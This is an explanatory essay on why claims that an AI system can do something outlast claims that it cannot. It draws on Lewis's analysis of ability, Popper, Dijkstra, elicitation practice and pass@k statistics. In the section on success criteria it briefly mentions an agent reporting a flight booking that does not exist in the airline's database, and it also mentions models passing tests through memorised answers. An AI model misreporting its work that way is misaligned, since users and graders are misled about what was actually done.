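# Why claims that an AI system can do something outlast claims that it cannot

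## What a claim about an AI system's abilities holds fixed

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can do a task (an affirmation) or cannot do it (a denial). The task might be passing a bar exam or finding a fault in a program. Researchers make these claims in papers, developers make them when they release a model, and several governments have made testing for dangerous abilities part of their AI policy. Testers have overturned many denials about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often by giving the same model a different instruction, more time or a tool. Affirmations have lasted better, though testers have overturned some of those too.

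Claims that an AI system can do something outlast claims that it cannot largely because they require success under only one set of test conditions. A claim that a system cannot do something requires failure under every set of conditions it covers, and it is hard to judge if it does not list those conditions.

### The parts of a test

A large language model is, at its core, a mathematical function. It takes in a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and returns a score for every token that could come next. The model's weights, which are numbers set during training, determine those scores. People need other software to hold a conversation with the model. A tokenizer cuts the user's text into tokens. After the function returns its scores, a sampling procedure converts them into probabilities and picks the next token, which is added to the list before the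 function runs again. Sampling has settings such as temperature, which controls how often the procedure picks a token other than the top-scoring one. Because sampling usually involves chance, the same model can answer a question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next.

The task defines the questions and what counts as a correct answer. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) illustrate this with two-digit addition in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* Each question is a pair of numbers, and the model succeeds if its output matches their sum. Testers still have to turn each pair into a prompt, the text given to the model. They could write only "What is 23 + 34?" or add a page of instructions and worked examples.

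Many tests also use a scaffold, which is software around the model that gives it tools, memory, retries and a loop in which to act. A model in such a scaffold is usually called an agent. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, notes that a test of an agent is a test of the model and the scaffold together. A test also has a budget, which limits how many tokens the model may produce, how long it may run, and how many attempts it gets. Testers write pass@k for the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

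The success criterion is harder to get right than it looks. An agent may report that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation, and a grader that relies on the report will pass the run. Graders can also fail runs that succeeded. Anthropic describes a flight-booking problem in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, and the test marked it as a failure. In another set of tests, some tasks asked for a script without saying where to save it, but the grader checked only one location. According to Anthropic's guide, when a leading model scores zero over many attempts, the task is most likely broken.

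A criterion must also specify how often the system has to produce the output. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has a tiny chance of printing the correct answer to any question, but nobody would say it can therefore do arithmetic. The required rate depends on the purpose of the test. For a harmful output such as hate speech, a single occurrence may be enough.

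### Where the model ends and its conditions begin

Harding and Sharadin explain background conditions with the example of a man named Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. To test him, someone has to decide how bright the room is, how long he may look at each vase, and whether he may pick it up and feel the glaze. These conditions are all external to Kevin, and each can change his score. For a language model, the background conditions are everything about the test apart from the weights and the task: the prompt, sampling settings, tools, time, and number of attempts.

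They also put the tokenizer on this list, which may seem odd, since developers train each model with one particular tokenizer. They include it because researchers do vary it in practice, and changing how the text was split has improved models' results on a set of abstract reasoning puzzles. They call the choice of what counts as part of the model "largely conventional" and suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a feature which stays the same in every evaluation of a model may as well count as part of it. They add that a sufficiently elaborate scaffold could reasonably count as a change to the model itself.

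An AI system may count as having an ability under one convention but not under another. Suppose a developer puts a perfect filter behind a chatbot, so that no harmful answer ever reaches a user. The product cannot give harmful answers, but the model inside it still can, and someone who obtained the weights without the filter could use that ability. Similarly, when a model adds two numbers by calling a calculator, this shows that the product can add for a customer, but not that the weights can compute the sum unaided. People who agree on every fact about a test may still disagree about what "the model" can do until they say whether they mean the weights alone or the whole product.

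### An invented example

Suppose testers ask a model to add pairs of twenty-digit numbers. They write three prompts and run each with and without a calculator the model can call. For each of the six combinations, they try 200 fresh pairs, allow one attempt per pair, and accept only the exact sum. The figures below are invented.

| Prompt | Success without calculator (invented) | Success with calculator (invented) |
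|---|---|---|
| "Reply with the sum only." | 3% | 5% |
| "Add column by column from the right, then give the sum." | 64% | 70% |
| "Use any tool you have, and check the sum before you reply." | 31% | 98% |

Suppose the testers require a success rate of 90%. Someone who has run only the first prompt, without the calculator, sees 3% and writes that the model cannot add twenty-digit numbers. This is correct for that one combination, but as a claim about the model it holds fixed both the prompt and the absence of a calculator without mentioning either. A more careful tester might add the calculator, see the score rise to 5%, and wrongly conclude that tools make no difference. With the first prompt, the model is told to answer immediately, which makes it less likely to call the calculator at all. It reaches 90% only with both the right prompt and the calculator. The narrower claim that the model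 cannot reach 90% without a calculator holds for all three prompts, although a fourth might disprove it. If the testers had required only 60%, the model would have passed with the column-by-column prompt and no calculator.

Here, "wider conditions" always means that more of a test's conditions may vary, so fewer are held fixed. Philosophers who write about ability also speak of a wider set of facts that a speaker holds fixed, which has the opposite effect. For example, if a speaker adds the absence of a calculator to the fixed facts, the right-hand column of the table, including the 98%, no longer applies.

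### Competence and performance

Psychologists dealt with misleading failures long before language models existed. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the knowledge behind a person's use of language, from performance, what the person actually says. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has not forgotten how to conjugate the verb. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that tests of machines need the same distinction, and shows how it has helped researchers study infants. Babies let go of their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. Researchers therefore tested infants without relying on hand control, by showing them some objects resting on a surface and others floating in the air. The infants stared longer at the floating objects, as they would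 if they had expected them to fall.

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) avoid the dispute over whether language models know anything by defining competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. A failed attempt then shows a lack of competence only if nothing else about the test caused the failure. In their example, researchers can test whether a model is sensitive to subject-verb agreement by showing it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asking which is better, or by measuring which sentence the model assigns the higher probability. The direct measurement often gives better results, presumably because judging a sentence explicitly is an extra task on top of tracking its grammar. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023)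 suggests treating the probabilities as evidence of competence and the response to the prompt as performance.

A tokenizer can cause similar failures. Language models became notorious for miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, point out that the model may receive the word as the three tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to their letters. They compare the mistake to a limit of perception and think it is little evidence of how well the model can reason.

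It is not always clear which demands are extras. Webb and colleagues reported that language models match or beat the average person on puzzles where the solver must work out how one string of letters was changed and change another the same way. Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that they lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions in a list, which the models did badly unless they could run a program. Millière and Rathkopf, who review the exchange, think the counting could explain the gap. They treat a demand as an extra if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability in question. Counting is an extra if the ability is spotting a shared relation. It is harder to set aside if the ability is solving unfamiliar puzzles of this kind unaided,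 so the dispute is partly about what the original claim meant.

This reasoning cannot excuse every failure, because blaming an obstacle implies that the system should succeed once the obstacle is removed. Firestone describes a case in which that prediction failed. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Since he failed even without the obvious obstacle, Firestone thinks it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language. Failure is therefore evidence of inability, but Grzankowski and colleagues treat the step from one to the other as an inference to the best explanation, which holds only while no rival explanation is as good. In the invented table, the instruction to reply with the sum only is an obvious rival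 explanation for the score of 3%.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that both failure and success can mislead. A student who cheats may pass an exam without knowing the subject, and a model may likewise pass a test because it has memorised the answers.

Competence in this sense differs slightly from success under some set of background conditions. Millière and Rathkopf discuss small networks that researchers trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where nine plus five is two. Partway through training, the networks had formed a general procedure for these sums, but memorised answers interfered with it on new problems until further training removed them. Millière and Rathkopf count the procedure as competence that the networks' performance hid. A tester who could change only the prompt or the budget might never have seen it, because the interference was in the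 weights. For someone deciding whether to release a model, it is more practical to ask whether the model would succeed under conditions that a user could bring about.

The search for such conditions is called elicitation, and failing to find conditions under which the model would have done better is called under-elicitation. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques. Testers write prompts that break a task into steps, give the model a command line or internet access, generate several answers and keep the best, build a scaffold, or have several copies of a model criticise one another's work. The institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as using five to twenty times as much computing power in training, so a test that omits these techniques can miss much of what a model can do.

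Testers have no settled rules for how far to go. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". A best-practice guide from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government testing bodies, leaves the design of scaffolds to other documents.

### Three kinds of reversal

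When an AI system does what a denial ruled out, it matters which system did it.

In a *same-weights reversal*, a model that failed at a task succeeds under new background conditions. The move from 3% to 98% in the invented table is one example. Millière and Rathkopf give a small real one from an experimental model called Huginn-0125, which can repeat an internal processing step as many times as its users choose. The model had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars to make lamps, and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". It favoured "jars" with few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", with more, although its weights had not changed.

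In a *further-training reversal*, a model that failed at a task succeeds after more training, often fine-tuning, which usually uses a small dataset. Training changes the model's weights, so it may have either revealed an ability the model already had or added a new one. People also disagree about whether the result is still the same model.

In a *successor reversal*, a later model or a different method succeeds. Anthropic reports that language models went from 40% to over 80% within a year on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real faults in open-source software. That rise would refute any claim that language models would never get past 40%, but it doesn't show whether the earlier models could have scored higher than they did.

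Only a later success with the same weights directly shows that the original denial was false of that model under wider conditions. Even then, a denial limited to stated conditions can remain true. The model in the table, for example, still scores 3% when testers ask only for the sum and withhold the calculator. Real cases are often mixed, because a developer may release a new model and a new scaffold together and report one improved score for the pair. Running the old weights in the new scaffold helps separate their effects. If the old model now succeeds, the earlier denial was wrong about it. Outsiders cannot run this test if the developer has withdrawn the old model.

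## Why wider conditions preserve "can" and threaten "cannot"

In the invented table, the model cannot add twenty-digit numbers when testers ask only for the sum, but it can when they supply a calculator and tell it to check its work. These statements don't contradict each other, because each holds different conditions fixed. The philosopher David Lewis explains why in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976), and his analysis of "can" is now part of what philosophers call the orthodox account of ability.

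On Lewis's analysis, something can happen if it is compossible with certain facts, meaning that it could be true together with them. The context of a conversation determines which facts count, though sometimes not very well. An ape can't speak Finnish, because its larynx and nervous system rule that out. Lewis's did not, so in a conversation about apes and people he could truthfully say that he can speak Finnish. But he had never learned the language, and he added: "don't take me along to Helsinki as your interpreter". If the facts that count include his lack of training, he can't speak Finnish.

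Lewis needed this analysis for a story about Tim, who travels back to 1920 and lies in wait the next year to shoot his grandfather. Tim has a good rifle, plenty of practice and a clear line of fire, so by ordinary standards he can kill him. But Grandfather died in bed in 1957, and relative to that fact Tim can't. Ryan Wasserman's retrospective *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (2026), which takes its title from Lewis, compares "can" to "rich". A person may call average Americans rich when discussing global poverty and not rich when discussing billionaires, without changing their mind about anyone's income.

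The word "everything" depends on context in a similar way. In Uzquiano's *Contextualism and Ability*, a traveller says "I packed everything", which is true if the list covers only things meant for the trip but false if it also includes furniture. Adding items to the list can make this claim false, but it can't falsify "I packed something" once that is true. "Can" resembles "I packed something", while "cannot" resembles "I packed everything" because it means that every condition on the list leads to failure.

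### The proof

Let C be the set of background conditions that a claim allows. Relative to C, the system *can* do the task if and only if it succeeds under at least one condition b in C, and *cannot* do it if and only if it fails under every condition in C. Let D be a wider set, which contains everything in C and possibly more.

Suppose the system can do the task relative to C. Then some condition b in C yields success. Since D contains everything in C, b is also in D, so the system can do the task relative to D.

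Now suppose the system cannot do the task relative to D, meaning it fails under every condition in D. Every condition in C is also in D, so the system fails under those too and cannot do the task relative to C.

A "can" claim that is true for C is therefore also true for the wider set D. A "cannot" claim carries over only from D to C, because a system that fails under every condition in C may still succeed under one that D adds. A single such success makes the claim false for D.

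In the addition example, let C be the three prompts without a calculator, and let D be C plus the same prompts with a calculator. If the testers require a 90% success rate, the model cannot do the task relative to C, because none of those prompts reaches 90%. It can relative to D, because one of the prompts with a calculator does. If the testers require only 60%, the model can already do the task relative to C, because the column-by-column prompt reaches that rate. It could then also do the task relative to D, even if every score with the calculator had been zero.

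The six combinations of prompt and tool give 63 non-empty sets of conditions. With a 90% requirement, only one combination passes, so "can" is true for the 32 sets that contain it and "cannot" is true for the other 31. If a tester starts with one combination and adds the rest in any order, the verdict changes at most once, from "cannot" to "can". With a 60% requirement, three combinations pass, and "cannot" is true for only 7 of the 63 sets.

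This does not mean that every denial will eventually prove false. A model that outputs only text, with nothing connected to it, cannot lift a box whatever prompt it is given. Widening the conditions cannot make a true affirmation false, but it may do so to some true denials, and we need experiments to find out how many.

### Swans and unicorns

The philosopher of science Karl Popper described the same asymmetry in scientific claims generally in *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*. No number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, but a single black swan would refute it. The claim that no prompt will get a model to do a task is of this kind. Claims of existence work the other way round. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of unicorns. Failing to find one in one place doesn't show that there are none elsewhere, but one sighting would prove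 that they exist. The claim that some prompt will get a model to do a task is likewise a claim of existence.

The comparison requires an open-ended list of conditions, such as all possible prompts, which nobody can run in full. The table has only six combinations, so testers can run them all and confirm a "cannot" claim limited to those six, though trying only 200 sums in each leaves some uncertainty.

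By Popper's standards, the critic also deserves some credit. Popper counted a claim as empirical only if experience could refute it, and held that a law has more content the more it rules out. "No prompt will get this model to 90%" rules out a great deal, and anyone who finds a prompt that does so can refute it. No number of failed prompts can refute "Some prompt would get this model to 90%," but that is no evidence that it is true. Such a claim deserves confidence when someone produces the prompt and other people can run it.

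### Objections to Lewis's analysis

Not all philosophers accept Lewis's account of "can", so it matters whether their objections also damage the proof. Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, assumes that Lewis meant *logical* compatibility with the fixed facts, and gives three counterexamples. There is no logical contradiction in a person speaking Finnish without having learned it, or in an ape with an ordinary larynx speaking it, so on this reading both can speak Finnish. Garrett's speaking Finnish is also logically compatible with Trump being President, so relative to that fact Garrett can speak Finnish, which is absurd.

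The cases of the untrained speaker and the ape show that logical compatibility is too easy a standard. They don't undermine the proof, because it doesn't use that standard. Whether a model succeeds under a given condition is an empirical question, which testers answer by running the model and grading its output.

The example about Trump is more of a problem because it holds one irrelevant fact fixed and lets everything else vary, so almost anyone can do almost anything. A "can" claim remains true under these wider conditions, but it no longer means much. Testers could empty claims about a model of meaning in the same way by allowing every possible prompt. Harding and Sharadin describe a prompt that tells the model to output 57 whatever the question is, then asks for 23 + 34. If that is an acceptable condition for testing addition, any model that can copy a number would count as able to add.

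Harding and Sharadin exclude such cases by requiring that addition be the best explanation of the model's output. One way to check this is to see whether the answer changes when 24 replaces 23 but stays the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. They say that a model has the ability if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds on the questions where its output passes this check. Because their definition still requires only *some* set of conditions, an ability in their sense also remains when the range of conditions is widened.

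Garrett also objects to the opposite error, holding too much fixed. Suppose nobody will kill the President next year. That fact is incompatible with anyone killing him then, but it doesn't follow that nobody can. Lewis agreed that ordinary talk about ability leaves out facts about the future, and he accused fatalists of covertly counting them. A tester would make a similar mistake by holding fixed the model's failure on Tuesday and concluding that it could not have succeeded then. By that reasoning, nobody has ever failed at anything they were able to do. Garrett's objections therefore restrict which sets of conditions support a sensible claim about ability, but they don't change the relation between a set and a larger one.

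Some also complain that relative answers are useless. Garrett quotes the philosopher James Van Cleve on a man menaced by a crocodile. On Lewis's account, the man can escape relative to some facts and can't relative to others, but he wants to know whether he can escape. A company deciding whether to release a model is in a similar position, and "it depends what you hold fixed" is not much help. But the decision usually determines which conditions matter. Harding and Sharadin point out that people who use a commercial model through a web application typically control only the prompt. A claim about what those people could get from the model should let the prompt vary and hold the rest fixed. If the worry is that someone will steal the weights, the tools and sampling settings must vary too.

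Several rival accounts of ability keep the features that the proof relies on. *Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan 2016) takes "John can swim across the river" to mean that John has some action practically available to him such that, if he tries to do it, he swims across. Giving John more actions to choose from cannot take this ability away. *Ability Modals as Causal Modals* (Santorio 2025) keeps a standard "some possibility" meaning and adds a presupposition, roughly that a state of the subject is causally sufficient for the act. Kadri Vihvelin, who thinks Lewis was wrong about Tim, holds that a person cannot do something if they would fail however hard and however often they tried, so her principle also makes inability depend on failure across a whole range of attempts.

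Lewis later proposed a different account, which Garrett reports from notes found after Lewis's death. On this account, a person is able to do something if there is no obstacle to it. An obstacle is something that prevents success and would still prevent it if things were slightly different. The instruction to reply with the sum only would hardly be an obstacle to addition, since changing one sentence of the prompt removes it.

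### Reliable success

Most claims about what AI systems can do require more than one correct answer. Harding and Sharadin think machine learning researchers mostly define a model as able to do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across the relevant questions. The strictest version of this definition requires that *some* condition in C yield success on *all* the questions in a set Q.

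If testers add conditions to C, it still contains the one that worked. If they add questions to Q, the model may fail on the new ones under that condition. The model that adds twenty-digit numbers with a calculator might fail on two-hundred-digit numbers if the calculator has no room for them. Raising the required success rate can also overturn a "can" claim. For example, the column-by-column prompt without a calculator passes when the required rate is 60% but fails when it is 90%.

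| Change to the claim | If "can" was true | If "cannot" was true |
|---|---|---|
| Allow more conditions | Stays true | May become false |
| Allow fewer conditions | May become false | Stays true |
| Require success on more questions | May become false | Stays true |
| Require a higher success rate | May become false | Stays true |

The row about questions applies when the model has to get every question right. If it only has to reach a certain percentage, new questions can raise or lower its score, and adding enough easy ones can turn a true "cannot" into a "can".

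The order of "some" and "all" matters too. Suppose one prompt works only for sums that involve carrying, and another only for sums that don't. Then every sum has a prompt that works, but neither prompt works for all of them. A tester who runs both and keeps the better result for each sum has not found a condition under which the model reliably adds. However, Harding and Sharadin allow a prompting strategy to be any function from questions to inputs, so a rule that checks for carrying and picks the prompt accordingly would count as a single condition. This seems fair as long as the rule doesn't do the addition itself.

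Some accounts of ability do not have the "some condition" form. On Romy Jaster's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes it, a person has the ability to do something if they succeed in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant situations in which they intend to do it. On this kind of account, widening the set of conditions can remove an ability. Suppose a model needs a score of at least 60% to pass under a condition, and has the ability if it passes under at least two thirds of the conditions. With the column-by-column prompt, it passes both with and without the calculator, so it has the ability relative to those two conditions. But it passes under only three of the six conditions, so it lacks the ability relative to the full set.

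Jaster's view fits some questions about AI better than the orthodox view does. A shop that uses a chatbot to serve customers cares how well it handles all the ways they phrase things, so one excellent prompt that nobody types is of little use. For someone worried about misuse, one working prompt may be enough to cause concern, because people can pass it on. The proof covers the claim that the model succeeds under some condition, but not the claim that it usually succeeds, even if the speaker uses "can" for both.

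A claim that a system can do something can also become false when the conditions are narrowed. The model that scores 98% with a calculator reaches at most 64% without one, so the developer's claim may be false for a customer whose version lacks the tool. Philosophers make a related distinction between general and specific abilities. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a trained tennis player who is miles from a court, without a racquet or ball, has the general ability to serve but not the specific one. A developer may be describing a general ability when the customer needs a specific one.

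Replacing a condition is different from adding one, although people often describe both as improving the setup. *I Believe I Can φ*, by Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, attributes to the linguist Angelika Kratzer a version of the orthodox account in which "can" concerns only the possibilities that rank as best in the context. A newly admitted possibility may therefore outrank the old ones and exclude them. Similarly, if a developer recommends a different setup, the claim that a model can do a task "in the recommended setup" no longer covers the old prompt, though that prompt may still work. The proof also applies only to "can" claims that were true in the first place, and a claim may not have been true if the model guessed luckily or had memorised the answers.

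### Why conversations tend to widen

The proof explains how widening the conditions affects a denial, but not why people who argue about AI keep widening them and rarely narrow them again. Part of the reason may be a general habit of conversation, which Lewis (1979) illustrates in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* with an elected official in an embarrassing position. When the official says that he must either destroy the evidence or claim that he did it to stop Communism, and asks what else he can do, Lewis replies that he could put the public interest first for once.

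Until then, both had been ignoring any option that would end the official's career. Lewis's reply would be false if they kept ignoring those options, so they start considering them, which makes the reply true. Lewis calls this adjustment accommodation. If the official then protests "I can't do that", he is mistaken, because the wider range of options still applies.

It is much harder to shrink the range again just by talking as if the ruinous options did not exist. Lewis said he didn't know why. The same thing happens when a critic says that a model can't add twenty-digit numbers and someone answers that it can with a calculator. Repeating "it can't" then sounds stubborn or wrong, so the critic has to add "without a calculator". That helps because, as Lewis observed, an explicit restriction stays in force for the sentences that follow. But few people restate their conditions each time, and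 headlines tend to leave them out.

It also matters whether the person who widens the conditions has shown a success or only mentioned a possibility. Lewis's other example is a man who says he can't be wrong that the cat is in the carton, because he can see it. A sceptic answers that he might be the victim of a deceiving demon. After that, the man can no longer truthfully say he can't be wrong, even though nobody has shown that there is a demon. Similarly, a person who tells the critic "you haven't tried a fourth prompt" has shown only that the critic's three prompts don't support a denial about all prompts, not that the model can add. If they run the fourth prompt and the model scores 95%, the denial about all prompts is false.

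### Was the critic wrong?

A critic who said the model couldn't add may feel cheated when someone gets it to 98% with a calculator, and Lewis's work offers the critic a good defence. The philosopher Peter Unger argued that hardly anything is flat, because nothing can be flatter than a truly flat thing, yet a desk is flatter than a pavement and something else is flatter than the desk. Lewis answers that Unger raises the standard of precision partway through the argument. The pavement was flat by the standard in force when people called it flat, just as "It is morning" was true when someone said it in the morning. In the same way, if the discussion was about what the model could do unaided, the critic was right, and the person who brought in the calculator changed the subject. Lewis saw no reason to think that a change brings people closer to the truth just because it is hard to reverse, even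 though the difficulty of returning to the narrower conditions may make the calculator result feel like the last word.

The defence works only if the original discussion excluded calculators, and many discussions leave this open. If a critic tries one prompt and writes that language models cannot do arithmetic, readers will reasonably take this as a claim about the models under any ordinary use. The critic's conclusion is often the best guide to which conditions the claim covered. If the critic concluded that the weights contain no reliable procedure for long addition, the claim concerns the unaided model, and a success with a calculator doesn't affect it. But suppose the critic concluded that students couldn't use the model to cheat on their arithmetic homework. That conclusion requires the model to fail with every prompt and tool a student has, including the calculator, so the denial was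 already false when the critic made it.

A critic may also introduce the restriction afterwards and say that "add" always meant adding without tools. Popper conceded that people can always escape a refutation by changing a definition, and proposed that scientific method should rule out such escapes. A restriction is a fair defence if the critic stated it beforehand or if the argument plainly depended on it. A developer makes the same kind of switch by demonstrating 98% with a calculator and a carefully chosen prompt, then telling customers who have neither that the model "can add". Lewis let his readers say either that Tim can kill Grandfather or that he can't, but insisted that they keep to one set of facts.

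## What repeated sampling shows and what it leaves open

Programmers faced the problem of proving a "cannot" long before language models existed, when they tried to show that software had no bugs. At a NATO conference in Rome in October 1969, the computer scientist Alan Perlis suggested that a number of well-studied test cases would be enough to solve the testing problem. Edsger Dijkstra replied, "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." The exchange appears in the conference report, *Software Engineering Techniques*, edited by Buxton and Randell (1970).

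In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra explained the remark with a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Each multiplication took some tens of microseconds, but trying every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years. A tester who treats the circuit as a black box can only try a sample, and may miss whole classes of critical pairs. His July 1970 essay, *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition*, adds that random tests will find only the most obvious blunders. Dijkstra's remedy was to study the mechanism's structure and reason that if certain cases work, all the others must too. That is hard with a language model, because its structure comes from training and not from a programmer's plan.

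The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception to the remark. If a function has finitely many inputs, trying them all can prove it correct.

In 2020 the writer Gwern Branwen applied the principle to GPT-3, an OpenAI model that people steered almost entirely through prompts: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." GPT-3 might fail because the prompt was badly written or had too few examples, or because the sampling settings were wrong. Gwern had often seen a reported failure disappear with a better prompt, and concluded that what mattered was whether *any* prompt worked. Gwern compared this to an IQ test, which a child who dislikes the psychologist can easily fail on purpose but which hardly anyone aces by accident. People also give absurd answers to surveys. Perhaps 4% will agree that lizard people rule the earth,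 but nobody takes this as evidence that humans can't think.

Gwern blamed most of GPT-3's mistakes on a limit on how much text it could take in, poor prompts, a tokenizer that hid the spelling of words, and unlucky random sampling. Gwern would rule these out before considering the idea that language models would never solve a problem.

This argument holds only if accidental success is unlikely. That is true of one attempt at an IQ test, but less obviously true when a model gets 10,000 attempts at each question.

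### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, so it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all k of them fail is (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success (p = 0.01), 100 attempts include at least one success about 63% of the time, and 300 attempts do about 95% of the time. A tester who tries once and sees a failure has learned very little about whether the model can succeed at least once in 300 tries.

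Attempts are independent if each starts afresh from the same prompt and the sampling is random. At temperature zero, the procedure always picks the top-scoring token, so every attempt should give the same output and repeated attempts add no information.

For a whole benchmark, testers calculate pass@k for each problem and average the results. The model's average success rate on a single attempt isn't enough to predict that score. If a model has a 1% chance of solving each of 100 problems, it will solve about 63 of them when given 100 attempts at each. If it always solves one problem and never solves the other 99, its average success rate is also 1%, but it will solve only that one problem in the same number of attempts.

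Testers don't know p, so they have to estimate it. A common method is to draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate what share of all possible groups of k attempts contains at least one success:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With one success in ten attempts, exactly half of all groups of five include it, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. Putting the observed rate of 10% into the first formula would give 41%. On average over many experiments, the counting method gives the correct answer and the shortcut comes out too low.

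### Ten thousand attempts

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how much repeated attempts help, using models that are now long out of date. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs in open-source software, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on competitive programming problems when it had 10,000 attempts at each. Pythia-160M, which is smaller still, went from 0.27% to 57% on a set of maths problems. All three models solved problems they had failed with one attempt, using the same weights and more attempts.

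Someone still has to find the correct answer among the wrong ones. Software tests can do this for code, but most maths problems have no such check. Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced a correct answer to 82.9% of the maths problems within 100 attempts and to 98.44% within 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried to pick one answer per problem, either by majority vote or with a second model that scored the answers. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the share of problems answered correctly from 40.50% to 41.41% at best. The claim that this model can solve 98% of the problems is therefore true only if someone with the answer key picks out the correct answers, so it is of little use to anyone who doesn't already know them.

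The researchers also checked for lucky guesses by reading 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's solutions to grade-school problems, all with correct final answers. The reasoning was correct in more than 90% of them. This is good evidence about that model but weaker evidence about Pythia-160M on harder problems, where guesses may account for more of the 57%.

### How many attempts are too many?

The program that picks every token at random, which Harding and Sharadin call UNIFORM, will eventually print the correct answer to any question. Brown and colleagues note that a language model would also solve every problem with unlimited attempts, as long as it gave every sequence of tokens some probability. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) describes how pass@k approaches the share of problems on which the chance of success is above zero as k grows without limit. For UNIFORM, that share is 100%. So the claim that a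 system can do a task in some number of attempts is true of nearly every system.

Saying that a model "can" solve a problem within k attempts is informative only if k is well below the number of attempts a blind guesser would need, which depends on the answer. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing succeeds within ten attempts 94% of the time, which is why *INFUSER* (2026) leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparisons. By contrast, if UNIFORM has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its chance of printing a particular 20-token answer is about 1 in 10^94.

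The table shows how many attempts a tester can allow before a blind guesser's chance of success exceeds 5%.

| Kind of answer | Chance that one blind guess is right | Most attempts allowed |
|---|---|---|
| One of four options | 1 in 4 | None |
| A whole number from 0 to 999 | 1 in 1,000 | 51 |
| One token out of 50,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 2,564 |
| One exact sequence of 20 such tokens | About 1 in 10^94 | About 5 × 10^92 |

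*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping k between about 2 and 32, because larger values give flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer by luck. Using one range for every test seems too crude, since it allows too many samples for multiple choice and unnecessarily few for computer programs, which are very hard to get right by guessing. Gemma-2B's 0.02% success rate on programming problems, though tiny, is far above what random tokens would achieve.

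The purpose of the claim sets a second limit on k, because the people it concerns must be able to make that many attempts and recognise a success. A programmer with good tests and a large budget might manage thousands, while a student without an answer key may effectively have one. The lower of the two limits should apply. Testers should also choose k before they see the results, because raising it until something succeeds would let them credit almost any system with almost any ability.

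A model that solves a problem within k attempts may still be unreliable, even when k is sensible. *Beyond Pass@k* proposes reporting the share of problems that a model solves in at least a stated fraction of attempts, such as half. UNIFORM would score almost zero on that measure when answers are longer than a token or two, however many attempts it got.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

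Pass@k is central to a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to train models to reason. A model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful responses more likely. This method is a main reason models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 did so much better at maths and programming than earlier ones.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained this way with the models they started from, called base models. The trained models did better when each had one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On one set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion weights led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. On a recent edition of AIME, an American maths competition,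 the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made the models' existing reasoning more frequent but added none and lost some.

An invented example with two problems shows how the curves can cross. Suppose the base model solves each problem 5% of the time, while the trained model solves the first half the time and the second never. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 25% and the base model 5%. With 100 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

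Guessing could produce a similar result. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone picking at random would get 23% of them within 256 attempts and 64% within 1,024, which Yue and colleagues call a realistic number of attempts. They therefore read the solutions to the AIME problems that the base model rarely got right. Of the six problems they could judge clearly, five had at least one solution with valid reasoning. The sample is small, but the curves also crossed on programming problems, where a solution has to pass every test.

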